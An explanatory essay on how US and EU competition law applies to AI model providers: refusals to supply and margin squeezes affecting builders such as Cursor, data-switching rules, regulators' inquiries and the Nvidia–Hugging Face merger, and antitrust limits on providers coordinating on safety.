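A company may normally choose its customers and set its own prices, but American and European competition law limit this freedom for companies with great market power. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by anticompetitive means, and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. Dominance means enough economic strength to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. Neither law punishes a company just for being that strong. A provider without that strength can cut off a builder or undercut it without breaking either rule, although it may still breach a contract.

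### When a powerful company must sell

The leading US case on refusal to supply is the Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), known as *Trinko*. A 1996 law obliged Verizon, New York's established telephone company, to let rivals use parts of its network. Rivals complained that Verizon was leaving their customers' orders unfilled, and regulators made it pay about $13 million. A law firm that bought phone service from one of those rivals then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act and lost.

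The Court gave several reasons for leaving even a monopolist free to refuse to supply competitors. Companies have less reason to build something valuable if they must share it. Judges would have to set the price and the other terms, which they do badly. And forcing competitors to negotiate with each other may help them collude.

The main exception comes from a 1985 case in Aspen, Colorado. One company owned three of the four ski areas and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because giving up profitable sales suggested that it expected to gain more later by weakening the rival.

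A hosted model resembles the Aspen lift tickets more than it resembles Verizon's network. Verizon had never offered the disputed parts of its network to the public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish their token prices, so a judge who ordered them to supply a builder could use those prices. Regulators could also order Verizon to share its network and fine it if it didn't. No American agency has that power over access to models, so one of the Court's reasons for not intervening in Verizon's case does not apply. But the Court placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, and it has never accepted the wider theory that the owner of an essential facility must share it.

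European law goes further, and how far depends partly on what the company built its facility for. In Bronner (1998), the European Court of Justice considered Mediaprint, a newspaper group that ran Austria's only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers. The publisher of a smaller daily, *Der Standard*, wanted to pay to use it. The Court said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it met three conditions:

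- It would probably eliminate all competition from the company asking.
- The dominant company had no objective justification.
- The service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

*Der Standard* lost because it could still reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks. It made no difference that its circulation was too small for its own delivery service to be profitable, because the publisher had to show that a second service couldn't be profitable even with a circulation like Mediaprint's. By the same reasoning, a start-up can't argue that a model is indispensable just because the start-up can't afford to train its own, when Anthropic, Google and others have each built a strong model.

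The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), known as Android Auto, made some refusal-to-supply claims much easier to prove. Enel, an Italian energy company, had asked Google to make its app for finding car-charging stations work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court held that because Google had developed the platform for other companies to use, its refusal could be abusive even if the app could survive without Android Auto and Enel and its competitors had kept growing. It was enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal hindered competition.

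The Court allowed Google to refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to build the connection within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate fee. The law firm Noerr, in *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025), explains that Bronner's stricter conditions still apply to facilities that a company built solely for its own use, and that access already given to others helps to show that a platform was not built that way. A model API exists to serve other companies' products, so it looks like a platform to which the stricter conditions don't apply. The comparison with Google's platform is imperfect because Enel wanted two programs to work together, while a company building on a model wants a continuing supply of costly computation.

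### When the wholesale price leaves no room

Pacific Bell, part of AT&T, sold internet service to households and also sold independent internet providers access to its telephone lines. One of those providers, linkLine, complained of a margin squeeze, meaning that Pacific Bell's wholesale and retail prices left it too little profit. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2009. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Puts the Squeeze on Price Squeeze Claims* summarises the rule: a company that has no duty to deal with its rivals at wholesale, and whose retail price is not predatory, doesn't have to leave them a profit margin. A price is predatory if it is below the seller's own cost and the seller can expect to make up the loss once rivals have gone, which American courts rarely find. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that two lawful prices don't become unlawful in combination, according to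 ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Antitrust ‘Price Squeeze’ Claim*.

Two years later the European Court of Justice's *TeliaSonera Sverige* (2011) reached nearly the opposite result. TeliaSonera owned the telephone lines to almost every Swedish household. It sold a wholesale broadband product to other companies, without any legal duty to do so, and sold broadband to households as well. The Court held that a squeeze can be an abuse in itself. Nobody has to show that the wholesale price was excessive or the retail price predatory. The test asks whether a rival as efficient as the dominant company could make a living between the two prices:

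Squeeze if: retail price − wholesale price of the same service < the dominant company's own cost of selling at retail

For the heavy coding user described earlier, the left side of the test is $200 − $432, or −$232. When the margin is negative, the Court considered it probable that the effect on rivals would be at least potentially exclusionary. An American court would look at the provider's own cost instead, and the $200 fee is above the earlier estimate of roughly $108 for serving this user. So, assuming the provider is dominant, the same two prices could break European law and be lawful in the United States.

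Evidence from one heavy user wouldn't settle a European case, though. A subscription also serves light users, and a court would have to compare prices that the companies actually charged over the same period, including the builder's discounts. At the average Codex use of $100 to $200 a month, a $200 fee leaves the builder between nothing and $100 for all its other costs. When the margin is positive, the complainant has to show that the squeeze still makes it harder to compete, for example by reducing profits. The provider could also argue that flat fees benefit consumers enough to outweigh the harm, provided the squeeze goes no further than those benefits require.

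The Supreme Court and the European Court disagree about what a squeeze is. The Supreme Court treats it as a milder form of refusal to sell, so a company that may refuse to sell at all may also sell on terms that leave the buyer no margin. The European Court treats it as an unfair way of trading, and Article 102 expressly forbids a dominant company to impose unfair prices. The Supreme Court also worries more than the European Court about mistaken verdicts, because they can discourage the hard competition that the law is supposed to protect. In Trinko, it described the chance to charge monopoly prices for a while as a useful reward for taking risks.

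*How Indispensable Is Indispensability?*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on TeliaSonera, criticises the European Court for explaining so little. The Court worried that applying Bronner's conditions to every disadvantageous price would leave Article 102 too little scope. The commentary responds that most pricing abuses concern ordinary customers, while a margin squeeze, like a refusal to supply, concerns help for a competitor. It also doubts that a squeeze can shut out rivals that have a good alternative supplier. The Court allowed for this by saying that a squeeze may have no anticompetitive effect if rivals can do without the product.

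Under TeliaSonera and Bronner alone, a dominant provider might have been safer closing its API than selling access at a price that squeezed its customers' margins. Android Auto reduces that odd incentive in Europe, because a provider that has built a platform for others can no longer rely on Bronner's conditions when it refuses one of them access.

| Conduct of a company with the necessary market power | United States | European Union |
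|---|---|---|
| Refuses a new customer | Almost always lawful | Can be an abuse, with a lower bar if the platform was built for others |
| Ends profitable supply to a rival | Unlawful in rare cases like Aspen | Can be an abuse without objective justification |
| Leaves rivals no margin | Lawful unless it had a duty to sell or its retail price is predatory | Can be an abuse if it could exclude equally efficient rivals |

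### A coding tool that loses one supplier

Suppose a coding tool buys models from several providers, and one of them, which handles 5% of the tool's traffic and sells a competing tool, decides to stop supplying it. Cursor was in roughly this position in August 2026. A refusal-to-supply claim would probably fail at the first step, because the tool would have to show that the provider was dominant. European courts usually presume dominance when a company has at least half the market, and American courts tend to require a larger share. If the market is for strong models that can write code, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX all compete in it.

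The tool could argue for a narrower market, such as models that can finish a long programming task unaided. European courts group together products that customers regard as interchangeable, and Fradkin's traffic data suggests that models are not fully interchangeable. For a few weeks after a release, one provider may have the only model that does some job well. But rivals have tended to catch up within months, and such a short lead is poor evidence that a company can ignore its competitors. European law also recognises collective dominance, where a few companies behave in the market as one. That would be hard to argue here, since Anthropic offered Cursor more capacity within hours of OpenAI's notice.

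Even if the tool's maker could somehow prove dominance, the availability of substitutes would be an obstacle. It would lose under Bronner, because the tool's users can switch to another model in the same menu. Under Android Auto, it could argue, surely correctly, that an editor with every leading model is more attractive than one with a gap. But it would still need to show that the refusal hindered competition among coding tools, and losing 5% of one tool's traffic is weak evidence of that. The maker of a tool whose users mostly wanted the missing model would have a much better case.

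A supplier may also argue that the customer broke its terms, but OpenAI's stated reasons concerned Twitter and xAI, not Cursor itself. A European court would ask whether distrust of a new owner justified complete withdrawal or whether a milder measure would have worked. The settlement of December 2026 weakens the defence a little, because OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models with stronger protections for their outputs. OpenAI could answer that those protections had not existed in August and took the two companies months to build. The security exception in Android Auto would help only if OpenAI could show a real danger to its service, and a sister company's past breaches are evidence of risk rather than a danger in themselves.

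In an American court, the defence would work differently. The Aspen verdict rested on the inference that the ski company had given up profits only to hurt its rival. A believable fear of copying defeats that inference by supplying another reason for giving up the profits. Cursor's users could also bring their own OpenAI keys, so OpenAI, unlike the ski company, hadn't refused to sell at the retail price.

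A security vendor that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing might have had a stronger claim, since no comparable model was on public sale for the first two months. But Anthropic's security defence would also have been strongest against such a vendor, which would have been asking for a model that Anthropic had not yet sold to the public.

Even a builder with a good case would win too late to use the model it wanted, which would have been retired long before the judgment. Enel launched its app in 2018, and the Court ruled in 2025. The prices in TeliaSonera dated from 2000 to 2003, and the judgment came eight years later.

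### Leaving a provider and being left

The EU also has rules about dependence on a supplier that apply even if the supplier isn't dominant. Since September 2025, its Data Act has let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice and move their data and other digital assets within 30 days. From January 2027, the old provider can't charge for the move. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules protect a customer who wants to leave. They don't protect a customer whose provider ends the service, so Cursor's only protection was the notice period in its contract.

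No court or regulator has decided whether the rules also cover model APIs, though the definition of a cloud service is broad. If they do, the contract-checking firm from earlier could take its stored instructions and files to a new provider and, from 2027, would pay no exit fee. It would still have to retest its software. The developers who used Cursor had no contract with OpenAI for Cursor's supply, so they could at most have used the rules to leave Cursor.

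A law that covered the other direction could require providers to give a minimum period of notice before ending supply, with exceptions for fraud and dangerous use. Windsurf, which got less than a week's notice, would have gained most from such a rule. The rule would hinder providers that needed to act quickly against a customer they had come to distrust, and the exceptions would be the hardest part to draft.

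### What the authorities have done

Competition authorities have mostly studied access to models rather than ordered companies to provide it. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, raise the cost of switching clouds and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The study matters to builders because a cloud company may invest in a provider, sell its models and compete with the builder at the same time.

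In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, and it revised them in 2024. The six principles are access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. Fair dealing is the most relevant to the dispute over flat-rate coding plans, because it covers companies that favour their own products or bundle them unfairly. The principles are guidance, so a builder can't sue a provider for ignoring them.

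The cases about Meta have gone further, but they concern access to a messaging service. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot from the channel businesses use to reach WhatsApp users, while its own assistant stayed in the app. Meta argued that the chatbots strained its systems. That December the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and in February 2026 the European Commission told Meta it intended to impose its own interim order. Meta then offered to admit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee.

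The WhatsApp cases are much easier for the complainants than a claim by a coding-tool company would be. Dominance is far more plausible because WhatsApp's users can't switch to a rival service unless their friends and family move with them. Authorities can also issue interim orders within months, and no other remedy is fast enough to be useful in a market where models last less than a year. An authority would need convincing early evidence to issue one against a model provider.

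The FTC's newer action against OpenAI and Anthropic has little to do with model prices or refusals to supply. The agency announced an inquiry into risks to consumers on 30 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October it demanded documents from the two companies about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The FTC enforces both competition and consumer-protection law, and this inquiry concerned possible harm to consumers. The agency could find that a provider had misled the public about its safeguards without addressing its prices or refusals to supply.

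An American merger inquiry is more directly relevant to builders' choices. In September 2026 Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the site from which many developers download open-weight models. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would close off an important channel for distributing models or tie Hugging Face's users to Nvidia's chips and software, according to Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*. European officials are examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site open and neutral among hardware makers, and ten civil society organisations have asked for a formal investigation.

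Nvidia would gain little by blocking downloads, since it sells more chips when more people run models themselves. It could more plausibly make models on Hugging Face easiest to run on its own chips, so that builders who left a model provider's API would come to depend on Nvidia's hardware. The harm would be limited, because anyone can copy open weights to another site and the licences let people keep sharing them. But if open models became less convenient to use, builders would have a weaker alternative to closed models, and closed providers would face less pressure on their prices.

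The EU may lack the power to review the deal. Normally at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million of annual revenue in the EU, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that also fell below the threshold, and the Court of Justice is due to rule in December.

### When providers cooperate on safety

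Agreements between competitors fall under stricter rules than the conduct of a company acting alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty apply to these agreements even if none of the companies is dominant. The Supreme Court called collusion "the supreme evil of antitrust" in *Trinko*. The European Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) that competitors can break EU law just by exchanging information that could remove uncertainty about how they intend to behave.

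Sharing information about abusive accounts is fairly easy to defend under competition law. The information is mostly technical and about the past, such as internet addresses, patterns of requests and stolen keys, and does not reveal future prices. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The risk grows when providers go from sharing information to jointly refusing a customer. As an invented example, suppose three providers each wrongly flag 1% of honest firms, independently of one another. The contract-checking firm has a one-in-a-million chance of losing all three if each acts only on its own flags, but about a 3% chance if they all ban any account that one of them flags. Having several suppliers would then give the firm almost no protection. Providers can avoid most of this risk by sharing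 the evidence but deciding separately, and by letting the customer appeal. The Supreme Court also noted in Trinko that when companies act together, a judge can simply order them to admit outsiders on equal terms. A small provider shut out of the sharing group might ask for such an order.

Agreeing on a slower pace is much harder to defend. If the leading providers agreed to delay their next models by six months, they would be limiting what customers can buy, and each could keep charging for its old flagship without worrying that a rival would release a better one. They would also have to tell each other their plans, the kind of information at issue in *T Mobile*. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the US Supreme Court that bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.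 Providers that defended a joint pause by arguing that racing makes them careless would be making a similar claim.

Supporters of coordination make a serious argument that a provider that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, while the public bears much of the harm if someone rushes out a dangerous model. Ordinary competition can't correct that, because the model's buyers aren't the only people at risk. European law leaves some room for this argument, since Article 101 exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers, provided that they restrict competition no more than necessary and don't eliminate it. American courts have also accepted joint safety standards when the process for setting them was fair to outsiders. A common test that every model must pass, with each company free to choose its own release date and price, would be far safer legally than an agreed delay.

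Scepticism about the providers' motives is still reasonable. They earn more if new rivals arrive late, and they could use safety to justify an agreement that delays those rivals. OpenAI could afford a test that costs tens of millions of dollars much more easily than a start-up could.

Governments could remove much of the legal doubt by setting the limits themselves. Companies generally don't break competition law by doing what a statute requires, and a statute would also bind providers that refused to join a voluntary pause. Without such a statute, an American company can ask the Justice Department for its view of a proposed agreement before signing it. The answer wouldn't protect the company from private lawsuits, but it would show whether the department considered the agreement a safety measure or a cartel.
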